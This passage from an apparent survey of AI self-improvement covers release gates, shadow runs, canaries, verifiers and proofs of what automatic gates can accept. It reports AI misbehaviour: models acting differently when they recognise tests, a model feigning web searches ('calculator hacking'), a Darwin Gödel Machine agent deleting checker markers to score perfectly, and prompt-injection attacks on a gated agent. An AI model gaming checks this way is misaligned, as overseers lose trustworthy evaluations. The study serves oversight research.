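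Replay predicted whether a problem would become more or less common better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods made a prediction, replay got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Replayed conversations also look like ordinary use, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector classified about 5% of both replayed and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

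Williams and colleagues badly underestimated the rate of one behavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. The main cause was that the replay software differed from the live service. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

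Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the tools' results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the second model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

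### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Google took a rule for its data centres straight from a simulator to full release. *AlphaEvolve*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, describes a system of the same name that uses a language model to write variations of a program and builds on those that score well. One of the system's targets was Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't take another job, so its free memory goes to waste.

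For each machine that could run a job, let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 cores and 80 GB free, so m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The rule prefers A, where the job uses up both resources in the same proportion. On B, it would leave only 2 cores to go with 72 GB.

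AlphaEvolve scored its candidates in a simulator built from past records of jobs and capacity. Google then tested the winner on recent records that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google introduced it across the whole fleet. The report mentions no shadow run or partial release in between. Later measurements matched the simulator's results, showing that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

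Going straight to full release carried limited risk because Borg itself determines which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. A bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine unable to run it. A simulator also suits this problem better than a shadow run because each placement changes the space left for the next job. A simulator can track those changes, whereas in a shadow run the real machines would have kept filling up according to the old rule's choices.

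Other changes went through different checks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model. It searched using half of a collection of real matrix sizes and was tested on the other half. The change made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, this is a modest case of a system improving itself. Another change sped up low-level code for attention, a central computation in language models. A mistake in that code could produce wrong results as well as slow it down, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

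Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses, including a circuit in Google's next AI chips and a change to the Spanner database that reduced the extra data it writes to storage by 20%, but doesn't describe the tests behind them. Production use is still unusual for this kind of work. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several systems that score infrastructure changes in simulators or similar test set-ups, and only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

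### Autonomous Topology Mutation

In *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) use a shadow run to gate changes to a team of AI agents that reorganises itself while it works. Software monitors each agent for six signs of overload, such as a long queue, frequent tool errors or a mixture of very different tasks. If the weighted sum of these signs stays above a threshold for three checks in a row, a language model proposes splitting the agent into two specialists. A coordinator takes over the old agent's address, so senders can keep using it.

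Every split must satisfy three invariants:

- I1, capabilities: neither new agent may have a tool or a level of trust that the original lacked.
- I2, memory: each item in the original's memory goes only to agents allowed to hold it, or the system records why it dropped the item. At most one agent may receive a highly sensitive item, such as a password.
- I3, shadow before live: the new team must first work alongside the original agent for W tasks without doing worse.

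The system can check I1 just by comparing lists of tools and trust levels. The check for I2 also depends on classifying each memory item correctly, and the check for I3 depends on a sample of tasks.

Sidik and colleagues set W to 5. The original agent and the new team both attempt the next five tasks, but users receive only the original's answers. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. The new team takes over if it has at least as many successes as the original and either a lower median time or fewer exposures of sensitive data. Otherwise the system discards it and waits five minutes before trying again. The wait doubles after each further failure, up to an hour.

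The main experiment compared four arrangements on three kinds of task, with 60 runs for each figure. The tools were stand-ins that returned artificial results.

| Arrangement | Research | Code repair | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90.0% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Tools split at random between two agents | 98.3% | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Split proposed by the language model | 98.3% | 61.7% | 100% |
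| The same split, with memory divided too | 98.3% | 48.3% | 95.0% |

The large gain in code repair came mostly from having two agents rather than one. The model's split succeeded five more times out of 60 than the random one, which could easily be chance. On the security tasks, exposures of sensitive data fell from 2.0 per task to zero with both the model's split and the random one. All three split arrangements used a filter that removes passwords and similar text, and the single agent did not.

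None of these figures measures the shadow gate, because the experimenters fixed the arrangement before each task began. The complete process appears in one logged run, where the trigger fired at step 41 and the new team took over at step 47. An earlier attempt at that run exposed a bug in which the software kept recalculating the threshold from all past readings, so under a steady overload the threshold rose with the load and the trigger never fired.

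In a small test with real tools, the single agent and the split pair each fixed the bug in all 15 trials. The single agent took 1.4 seconds on average, and the pair took 2.7. Given those results, the commit rule would have rejected the split unless it reduced exposures.

### How little five tasks can show

Suppose the original agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new team on only 80%. Over five independent tasks, the new team has about a 51% chance of meeting the success condition by matching or beating the original's number of successes, even though it fails twice as often. Because each accepted team becomes the standard for the next comparison, such losses can accumulate, as in bio-creep.

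Rare failures need far more tasks. The calculation for the sorting routine's 1,000 test lists applies here too. After n independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

After five tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%. After 300, it is still about 1%, and lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure. Replay can cover more cases than a shadow run because it doesn't have to wait for new ones to arrive, but it can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

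### Nobody responds to a shadow answer

A longer shadow run would not show how people react to the candidate. Suppose a new version of a customer-service agent gives shorter answers, and confused customers write back with questions. In a shadow run, customers see only the old version's answers, so those questions never arrive. Williams and colleagues' replay has the same limitation because it generates just one reply per conversation. This may not matter much for ordinary chat, since simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials.

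In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate that can block an agent's individual actions, and proves that records of past behaviour without the gate can't, in general, show how much it would have to block. Two agents can behave identically when nothing stops them, each sometimes attempting a forbidden action and then doing something harmless. If the gate blocks the forbidden action, one agent gives up, but the other may try a second forbidden action. The gate may therefore have to block more of the second agent's actions, even though the records made without it look the same for both agents.

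Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions, with and without a gate. With a small language model as the gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a larger model, the figures were 29 and 22. According to Ray, the attacks that succeeded only with the gate on are evidence that blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

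A shadow run can also have real effects, because discarding a candidate's answer doesn't stop the candidate from sending an email or charging a credit card. A sandbox can block such actions or simulate them, but then the results are only as realistic as the simulation. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives a subtler example, in which both versions share a cache, a store of recently used data. Requests to one version fill the cache for the other, so the candidate looks faster than it is.

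### Release to a few users

To learn how users respond, the operator has to let some of them use the candidate. Google calls this limited trial a *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by 1 percentage point. This limits the harm, but such a small rise is easy to overlook, so the operator has to measure the two versions separately.

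The operator should also run the old and new versions at the same time. Comparing Monday's results for the new version with Sunday's for the old one would mix the effect of the change with the difference between a working day and a weekend. A short trial at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Versions running at the same time may still affect each other. If the new version overloads a shared database, both slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends checking the new version against fixed performance standards as well as comparing it with the old one.

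The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Chamley, an architect at Google Cloud. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a similar benefit from limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. That use revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

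### Verifier strength and recoverability

Some bad changes will get through all these stages. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose a rule for which changes a platform may adopt without a person's approval. The rule depends on how reliable the gate's verifier is and how easily the platform can undo a mistake.

They measure verifier strength, σ, by having the verifier and a trusted reference judge the same recorded runs. Let a be the number of runs that the verifier correctly accepts, b the number it correctly rejects, c the number it wrongly accepts and d the number it wrongly rejects. Then

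σ = (ab − cd) / √[(a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)]

In a test on simulated airline customer service, the reference mainly checked whether the booking database ended up in the right state. A language model judging the runs correctly accepted 30 and rejected 38, but wrongly accepted 4 and rejected 8, which gives a σ of 0.70. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. Plain accuracy could make the second kind look good, because a verifier that approved everything would be 90% accurate if 90% of the runs were good.

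Recoverability has three parts:

- Re-approval, g, is 0 if the platform kept the old version and can simply put it back. It is 1 if someone has to create a replacement and get it past the gate.
- Restoration fidelity, ρ, is the share of test tasks that have the same result after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius, β, is the share of test tasks whose result was different while the change was live.

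Agents vary from run to run, so Wang and Qi also compare the unchanged agent with itself to see how much variation is normal.

The rule allows a change to go live without human approval only if g is 0 and σ reaches a set minimum. If the platform has not measured either value, it refuses the change and records what is missing. A rejection, by contrast, means the candidate looked worse than the incumbent. On Wang and Qi's platform, changes to prompts, tool descriptions and skills can go live automatically, but new model weights need a person's approval. The platform keeps the old weights, but its verifier for weight changes is a language model that may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

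One of the platform's own gates had failed in this way. It scored sets of training examples and was meant to give lower scores to sets in which a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. In the configuration the company was using, it gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. It never reported an error, so people had assumed it worked. Nine of the 37 configurations Wang and Qi tried gave scores that were unaffected by the imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, and both larger models detected the imbalance in the same inputs.

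Deleting the information the gate is meant to judge and checking whether the score changes is a simple test that would have caught the fault. A more exact instruction, to give at most 0.10 if one source supplied more than half of the examples, fixed it. The gate followed this instruction in all 30 runs, whereas it never scored that low in 30 matching runs with the original wording.

The evidence that weaker verifiers choose worse changes is less clear. Wang and Qi corrupted the reference's verdicts at random to create verifiers of known strength (σ). As σ fell from 1 to about 0, the success rate of the chosen change dropped by up to 6.7 percentage points, but with 20 test tasks this trend was not statistically significant. They estimate that confirming it would take about 220 tasks.

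Their results on undoing changes are stronger. When they restored a saved prompt, 95% of tasks had the same result as before the change, matching the rate when they ran the unchanged agent twice. This was expected because the prompt was identical. They then hid the old prompt and had a model try to reverse the change. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with the 98% that normal variation alone would give. The gate also rejected all three, so a platform without the old prompt could not have undone the change.

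Even a perfect undo can't take back answers that users have already received. Three accepted changes altered the results of 24% to 28% of tasks while they were live, compared with 8% from normal variation. The changes turned 18 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures, so comparing total successes, as Sidik and colleagues' commit rule does in part, would have shown almost no difference. Wang and Qi's own rule doesn't limit the share of tasks a change can affect either, so a change that affects a large share can still go live automatically.

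The language model's σ of 0.70 is also uncertain, because the 80 runs covered only 20 separate tasks, each run four times, and all four wrong acceptances came from the same task. The 95% confidence interval for σ is 0.36 to 1.00. Showing that a verifier wrongly accepts less than 5% of failures takes about 59 different failed tasks with no wrong acceptances, by the same formula that gives the bound of 1% after 300 tasks.

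### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone by restoring a saved copy. Ray proves that no gate can let such an action through and enforce a requirement that something else happen later.

A policy might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once whether to allow it. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the policy and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that someone would have confirmed. No gate can prevent every violation of this policy without also blocking some permitted behaviour. Better judgement of past events doesn't help, because the confirmation would come only after the gate has decided.

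Ray's general result is that a gate can do both only for policies whose violations happen at a definite step that the gate can recognise from the proposed action and what came before it. A limit on total payments qualifies, because the gate can block the payment that would exceed it. So does a ban on sending email after the user has withdrawn permission. The confirmation policy doesn't qualify, because the confirmation could still arrive however long the wait has been. A deadline would make the violation definite, but the payment would already have gone out by then.

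One workaround is to delay the action or reverse the order. For example, a system that can hold a payment can release it when the confirmation arrives. Similarly, when a system changes itself, a gate can't enforce "adopt this version only if it turns out to be harmless", but it can stop the system from deleting the old version until the new one has completed 300 tasks. It can also raise the new version's share of traffic from 5% to 20% only after good results at 5%.

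## Why a gate does not find improvements: SEA and Safe Harness

A gate can reject a bad sorting routine, but it can't write a better one. The number of improvements a system adopts depends on three quantities: the number of proposals it can afford to test (N), the share of proposals that are real improvements (q), and the share of real improvements that the gate accepts (a). The expected number of adopted improvements is

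N × q × a

With 1,000 proposals, q = 1% and a = 30%, the proposer produces 10 real improvements on average and the gate accepts 3 of them. Even a perfect gate could accept only those 10. If q is 0, the expected number of real improvements is 0 however many proposals there are, and anything the gate accepts is a mistake.

The three quantities affect one another. Testing each candidate on more data raises a but leaves money for fewer candidates. If doubling the data cut the number of candidates to 500 but raised a from 30% to 70%, the system would expect 3.5 improvements instead of 3. A strict error budget lowers a, as it did in one simulation of the Statistical Gödel Machine, where the system lost three-quarters of its useful changes.

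Wang (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, proves a related bound on time. The theorem assumes that, as long as an improvement exists, each round has a probability of at least p of producing one worth at least Δ. If V₀ is the gap between the current score and the maximum, the expected number of rounds to reach a chosen target is at most

V₀/(p × Δ)

For a gap of 0.4, a p of 1% and gains of 0.02, this comes to 2,000 rounds if the gate accepts every such improvement, and about 6,700 if it accepts only 30% of them. The theorem assumes that p is above zero, but the gate does not ensure this.

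### SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system that pairs gates with components for producing better candidates. Its language model is frozen, and only the adapter and the harness around it can change. The adapter sets how often the agent uses each of several short strategy instructions, such as making the smallest possible edit. The harness includes the prompts, tools, step limits and memory. Controllers outside the agent propose and check the changes.

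The gate runs the current and proposed harnesses on the same tasks and scores each result from 0 to 1. It takes a cautious lower estimate of the average gain and subtracts an allowance for how much the change shifts the results. The proposed harness passes if the difference is at least −0.02. Because a slightly worse harness can pass, small losses can accumulate over successive changes, a problem called bio-creep.

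The error budget is 5% over any number of attempts. Attempt k gets

0.05/[3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)]

which is 3.1% for the first attempt and 0.026% for the tenth. The gate is very strict as a result. By Sengupta's formulas and default settings, the first candidate would need an average advantage of at least 0.5 to pass on 52 tasks. Accepting a gain of 0.10 would take nearly 1,000 pairs of runs.

Sengupta's main point is that such gates can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten attempts at p = 5% therefore give a 40% chance of success, but no number of attempts helps when p = 0. On some tasks the model returned the same partial fix every time, so the gate had no alternatives to choose from.

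This is true of the gate but not quite of the whole system, because a new tool, once the proposer comes up with it, can let the same model solve tasks it couldn't solve before. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without changing its model.

SEA therefore has five mechanisms for supplying better candidates:

- Repeated attempts. The agent tries a task several times and keeps the result that scores best. It can also start a new attempt from the best one so far, with an explanation of why that one failed.
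- Small steps. The model proposes several different one-line edits to the best patch so far. The search keeps the most promising results and remembers which edits failed.
- Tests written from the bug report. The model writes scripts that reproduce the bug, and SEA keeps a script only if it fails on the unrepaired code. A patch scores the fraction of these scripts that it makes pass. Reproducing a bug is usually easier than fixing it.
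- Control of the search. SEA abandons lines of search that have stopped making progress, keeps a varied set of partial patches, and gives priority to files where earlier edits helped.
- Repair of the harness. When the model's edits fail to apply to the code, SEA tries small fixes to the editing process and adopts those that measurably help.

The agent can work towards passing the tests from the bug report without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests, which are used only to grade the final patch. A wrong patch can still pass the bug report tests, for example if it handles only the case in the report.

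### SEA on 52 software tasks

Sengupta drew 52 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. All but one came from two Python projects, Django and Matplotlib. The control had the same surrounding software and strategy instructions as SEA, but with all of SEA's algorithms switched off. The table shows some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Configuration | Tasks solved out of 52 |
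|---|---|
| One attempt, no strategy instructions | 28 |
| Control | 29 |
| Small-step search only | 32 |
| Tests from the bug report only | 32 |
| Full system | 34 |
| Harness gate only | 36 |

The full system solved 5 more tasks than the control. With another model, GLM 5.2, it solved 28 tasks and the control solved 24. The choice of model mattered more, because single attempts solved between 18 and 28 tasks depending on the model.

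These gains don't measure the effect of the harness gate, because the full system ran without it. One round of that gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for all the other controllers together. Sengupta also left out repeated attempts, because the trial of that mechanism never produced a second attempt and the agent solved only 26 tasks.

When the harness gate ran alone, it accepted no changes, yet that run had the highest score in the table, 36. Sengupta attributes this score to luck, since the agent was running in the control configuration. If so, chance alone can produce a difference of 7 tasks, more than either of the claimed gains. Alternatively, the run may have benefited from extra attempts, because SEA can submit a good patch from a rejected harness.

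Each result comes from a single run. Even if the full system had solved everything the control solved plus 5 more tasks, a 5-to-0 split would occur by chance one time in 32. That evidence would be too weak for the first attempt under the Statistical Gödel Machine's budget. The logs show that the agent ran about 50% more tests than in the control, which is some evidence that the new mechanisms helped.

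Every configuration failed the same 10 of the 52 tasks. Sengupta regards these as beyond the reach of the model and harness, but 13 failed runs per task don't prove that the chance of success is zero. A system that solves a task one time in five would still fail it 13 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### The Safe Harness theory

The Safe Harness theory divides each attempt at self-improvement into three steps. The proposer generates candidate harnesses, the gate certifies those that have enough evidence, and the system adopts a certified candidate or keeps the current harness.

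A candidate often fixes some failures and breaks some things that used to work, so the theory measures the two effects separately. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Let L be the candidate's improvement on tasks where the incumbent fails, counted as a share of all tasks, and let D be the average change, in either direction, on tasks where the incumbent succeeds. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

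Suppose the incumbent fails on 40% of tasks. A candidate fixes some of those failures, which adds 6 percentage points to the overall success rate, and changes the success rate on the other 60% by 5 points on average. In the worst case, every change on those tasks is a loss, which lowers the overall rate by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the net gain is at least 3 points.

The designers set a minimum for L and a maximum for D. A candidate that meets both limits is *qualified*. The gate certifies a candidate only if the evidence shows, after allowing for sampling error, that it meets both.

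Let P be the probability that one proposal is qualified, and P⁺ the probability that it is qualified by a wide enough margin for the gate to be sure of recognising it. If the gate's error estimates hold with probability at least 1 − β, the chance of adopting a qualified candidate from N independent proposals lies between

(1 − β) × [1 − (1 − P⁺)ᴺ] and 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

With 20 proposals, P = 10%, P⁺ = 3% and β = 5%, the chance is between 43% and 88%. The upper limit holds for any method of choosing among the proposals, however good its tests are. More data can bring P⁺ closer to P, but raising P requires a better proposer.

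In the theory, each adopted change has a guaranteed minimum gain and a small probability that the guarantee is wrong. If the tasks stay the same over a run of many updates, the total gain is at least the sum of these minimum gains, except with a probability no greater than the sum of the error probabilities. But this doesn't guarantee that the system will find another improvement. The theory includes a proof that two systems can be identical through their first successful update, and then one improves again while the other never does.

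A gate can also block progress by allowing too much for possible losses. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 96% of tasks, and the rule assumes that a candidate could fail up to 5% of those. Fixing every remaining failure would add only 4 points, less than the 4.8 the rule deducts for possible losses, so no candidate can pass. Measuring each candidate's actual losses removes this limit. The remaining obstacle is the amount of testing needed, which grows as the possible gains get smaller.

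### Too few good proposals or too little evidence

A system that has stopped adopting changes may lack good proposals, or its gate may lack the evidence to recognise them. The acceptance record alone can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't show how good the rejected candidates were. The Safe Harness theory distinguishes them by testing a sample of all candidates, including rejected ones, on extra tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate has used. The proposer is the problem if few of them are qualified, but if many are qualified and the gate certifies few, the gate needs more evidence.

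In an experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, a language model produced 288 candidate harnesses, 96 by each of three methods. The gate tested each candidate on 48 tasks. A separate audit then ran every working candidate three times on each of 56 other tasks. To qualify, a candidate had to gain at least 5 points from earlier failures and change the results on earlier successes by no more than 50 points on average.

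| How the model produced candidates | Qualified in the audit | Certified by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37 | 2 |
| By revision, without knowing which answers were right | 25 | 0 |
| By revision, with pass or fail results | 33 | 0 |

The audit put q at about 33% (95 of 288), but the gate accepted only about 2% of those 95 candidates. Doubling the number of proposals would have yielded about two more adoptions, while a gate with enough data might have certified dozens of candidates.

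But 33% probably overestimates the share of real improvements. Some candidates will have qualified by luck, and the limit on losses among earlier successes is so loose, at 50 points, that a qualified candidate could still be worse overall. The strongest evidence of a real improvement comes from a rejected candidate, which succeeded in 89 of 168 audit runs, compared with 56 for the incumbent. On the gate's own tasks, it gained 14.6 points from earlier failures, but 48 tasks were only enough to establish a gain of 3.8 points with confidence, and the rule required 5.

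Wang suggests a simpler way to diagnose the problem from the logs. If the acceptance rate falls towards zero, the proposer has run out of improvements. If the gate keeps accepting changes that raise the score on its own tests but not on separate tasks, the test data have run out of useful information. This diagnosis may work for Wang's gate, which accepts any observed gain. But the DS-1000 experiment shows that a low acceptance rate can have another cause when the gate requires strong evidence.

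### Whether gates help the search indirectly

A gate might still help a system find improvements by making it safe to use a bolder proposer. Suppose 1% of a cautious proposer's changes bring a gain of 1 point each, while 0.5% of a bold proposer's changes bring 5 points each and most of the rest do harm. The bold proposer would be unusable without a gate. With a sound gate that accepts 30% of real improvements, the expected total gain from 1,000 proposals is 3 points for the cautious proposer and 7.5 for the bold one. The arithmetic is correct, but neither the SEA nor the DS-1000 experiment compares cautious and bold proposers behind the same gate.

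There is better evidence that a stricter gate can give the search a better version to build on. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared two gates for agents that edit their own written instructions. The usual gate accepted any edit that raised the average validation score. The stricter one, SAGE, checked each validation task separately and accepted an edit only if it fixed more tasks than it broke, by a margin larger than chance would explain. With break-even odds, fixing eight tasks and breaking none is enough, but fixing five and breaking three is not.

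Both gates used the same proposer, number of proposals and computing budget. From the same incumbent, SAGE accepts only edits that the usual gate would also accept. Yet SAGE led to the highest final score in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models. On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, the score with DeepSeek-V4 rose from 34.15% to 48.78%, and the share of already solved tasks broken by accepted edits fell from 36.5% to zero.

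Twenty out of twenty is unlikely to be chance, although individual differences may be small. The two LiveMath scores correspond to 14 and 20 right answers out of 41, so the gain may be only six questions. The experiment also doesn't show that q rose, because SAGE may have done better only by keeping out harmful edits, without making the proposer more likely to find good ones.

A gate's results can also guide the proposer. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the proposer receives summaries of earlier edits and patterns of failure that a verifier has confirmed. In SEA, about half of the proposed edits were failing to apply, apparently because the model had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines. Removing the signs fixed none of 34 failed edits, so SEA rejected that repair and looked for another.

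The DS-1000 experiment tested feedback more directly by giving the proposer pass or fail results on its own practice tasks. This didn't increase the number of candidates that met the loose target. Under a stricter target, 14 of 96 candidates qualified with this feedback and 8 of 96 without any revision, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Detailed feedback from the gate's own tests can also lead the proposer to fit those tests instead of improving.

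A strict gate can also hinder a search, because it rejects changes that temporarily lower performance, like those that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. SEA reduces this problem by separating the search from deployment. If a rejected harness produces a strong patch, SEA keeps the patch and can test the harness again in a later round, while the incumbent harness stays in use.

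## Proved limits on what an automatic gate can accept

The gate in the DS-1000 experiment missed most of the good candidates because it had too little data. Some misses would remain with any amount of data. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

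The proof uses a simple score. A program p has a score J(p) of 1 if it outputs 1 when started on the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A candidate q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let V be any gate that always halts. The following candidate q defeats it:

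1. q runs a copy of V on the pair (p, q) to find out whether V accepts q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

V always halts, so it either accepts or rejects q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement on p, so V is not complete.

This requires q to use its own code as data. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a q exists. Programs that print their own text use the same technique.

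The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some program scores higher than another. If the score is 1 for sorting every list correctly, the troublesome candidate sorts correctly if the gate rejects it and scrambles lists if the gate accepts it. The theorem as stated does not cover a score for speed, because two programs with the same outputs can take different times.

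*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same limit from Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no procedure that always halts can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and they have published Lean proofs of their three main theorems.

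### Finding one improvement is no easier

Moser and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to a gate that doesn't have to judge every candidate correctly. The gate only has to pick one improvement from the proposer's list whenever the list contains one, and it may read the proposer's code first. They show that no program that always halts can do this for every proposer.

A proposer can first suggest a program q and then suggest only copies of the incumbent, which scores 0. When run, q computes which suggestion the search program picks from this list, then outputs 0 if the pick is q and 1 otherwise. If the search program picks q, then q is no improvement. If it picks a copy of the incumbent or nothing, then q is an improvement and the search program has missed it.

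### Randomness, secrecy and memory

A gate that flips coins faces the same limit. Suppose that for every pair of programs it gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3, and that it halts however the coins fall. A second program could then run through every sequence of flips, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This second program would always be right without using any randomness, which the theorem rules out.

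The Statistical Gödel Machine doesn't contradict this. It limits wrong acceptances but doesn't guarantee accepting every improvement, and it measures an average score on test examples rather than a program's behaviour over an unlimited run.

Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn much about a hidden gate from its decisions. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and an agent still got a perfect score by deleting the markers the program looked for.

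Adding memory to a gate doesn't remove the limit. The gate may then treat the same candidate differently at different times, but at any given moment, with its memory as it stands, it is an ordinary gate that some candidate defeats. Splitting the gate into several communicating programs doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate them all.

The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that uses human judgment. It also doesn't show that people would make better decisions.

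### The improvements that proof gates miss

Designers can choose whether a gate errs by accepting bad changes or by rejecting good ones. A proof gate rejects every change that arrives without a valid proof, so it is sound but can't be complete. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements, even if proposers have unlimited time to look for proofs.

To prove that q improves on p under the score J, a proposer has to show that q outputs 1 and that p doesn't. The proposer can show the first by running q. The second is harder if p runs forever, because no finite run can confirm that p will never output 1.

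Suppose every true improvement had a proof in the gate's logic. A computer can list all valid proofs, so every program that never outputs 1 would eventually appear in the list as the worse program in some pair. Running a program while listing the proofs would identify it if it does output 1. This would decide whether any given program ever outputs 1, which is impossible because it is a form of the halting problem. So some improvements have no proof. If there were only finitely many of these, the designers could add them to the gate as exceptions and get the same contradiction, so there must be infinitely many.

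For a sorting routine, the difficulty comes from the candidate, because a proof has to cover its behavior on infinitely many lists. The theorem doesn't imply that any useful routines lack proofs, and the textbook sorting algorithms all have them.

Hasan (2026) proves a similar limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, using the length of the shortest program that produces an object (its Kolmogorov complexity). No fixed sound verifier can certify every system that complies with a policy if the systems can be arbitrarily complex. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each system instead. This saves the verifier from searching for one, but Moser and colleagues' limit still applies as long as the logic stays the same.

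### What a time limit restores

The impossibility depends on programs that may run for any length of time, but real tests have time limits. Let the proxy score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the gate considers at most B proposals and allows the proposer a fixed number of steps to produce each one. Moser and colleagues prove that, when improvement is measured by the proxy score, a gate can be sound and also find an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one.

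The gate runs the incumbent for up to T steps, then does the same with each proposal and returns the first one that scores higher. If each limit is a million steps and there are 100 proposals, this takes at most about 201 million steps.

The self-referring candidate no longer works. It would have to run the gate to compute the gate's decision, but that takes more than the million steps the candidate has, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between decisions, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

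The result extends to agents that interact with an environment, under stricter conditions. The agent must have a limited number of steps, finitely many possible actions and observations, and a time limit for each action, and the gate must have the exact probabilities of what happens next. An agent that acts for 5 steps and receives one of three observations each time has at most 3⁵ = 243 possible histories. With 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion, so a score that a gate can calculate in principle may still take too long to compute in practice.

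### Proxy drift on four tasks

Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can be right about the proxy score every time while the true score falls. Their proof uses a chain of programs and requires neither self-reference nor a hostile proposer.

Suppose there are four tasks and a time limit of T steps. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually gets right, and the proxy score is the number it gets right within the limit. In the table, "slow" means a correct answer that arrives just after the limit.

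| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| After update 1 | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After update 2 | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and one slow answer wrong. The gate's proxy score counts only the gain, because it already counted slow answers as failures. With 2k tasks, this continues for k updates, while the proxy score rises from 0 to k and the true score falls from 2k to k.

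Unlike bio-creep, this drift involves no measured loss. Comparing each candidate with every earlier version doesn't prevent it, because the last version also beats the original on the proxy score. Nor does an error budget, because the gate measures the proxy score correctly.

A longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. The system can then go back to the original version if it has kept a copy. It is an open question how fast a proposer could cause drift if it learned the schedule of the longer tests.

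### Bounded risk over an unlimited run

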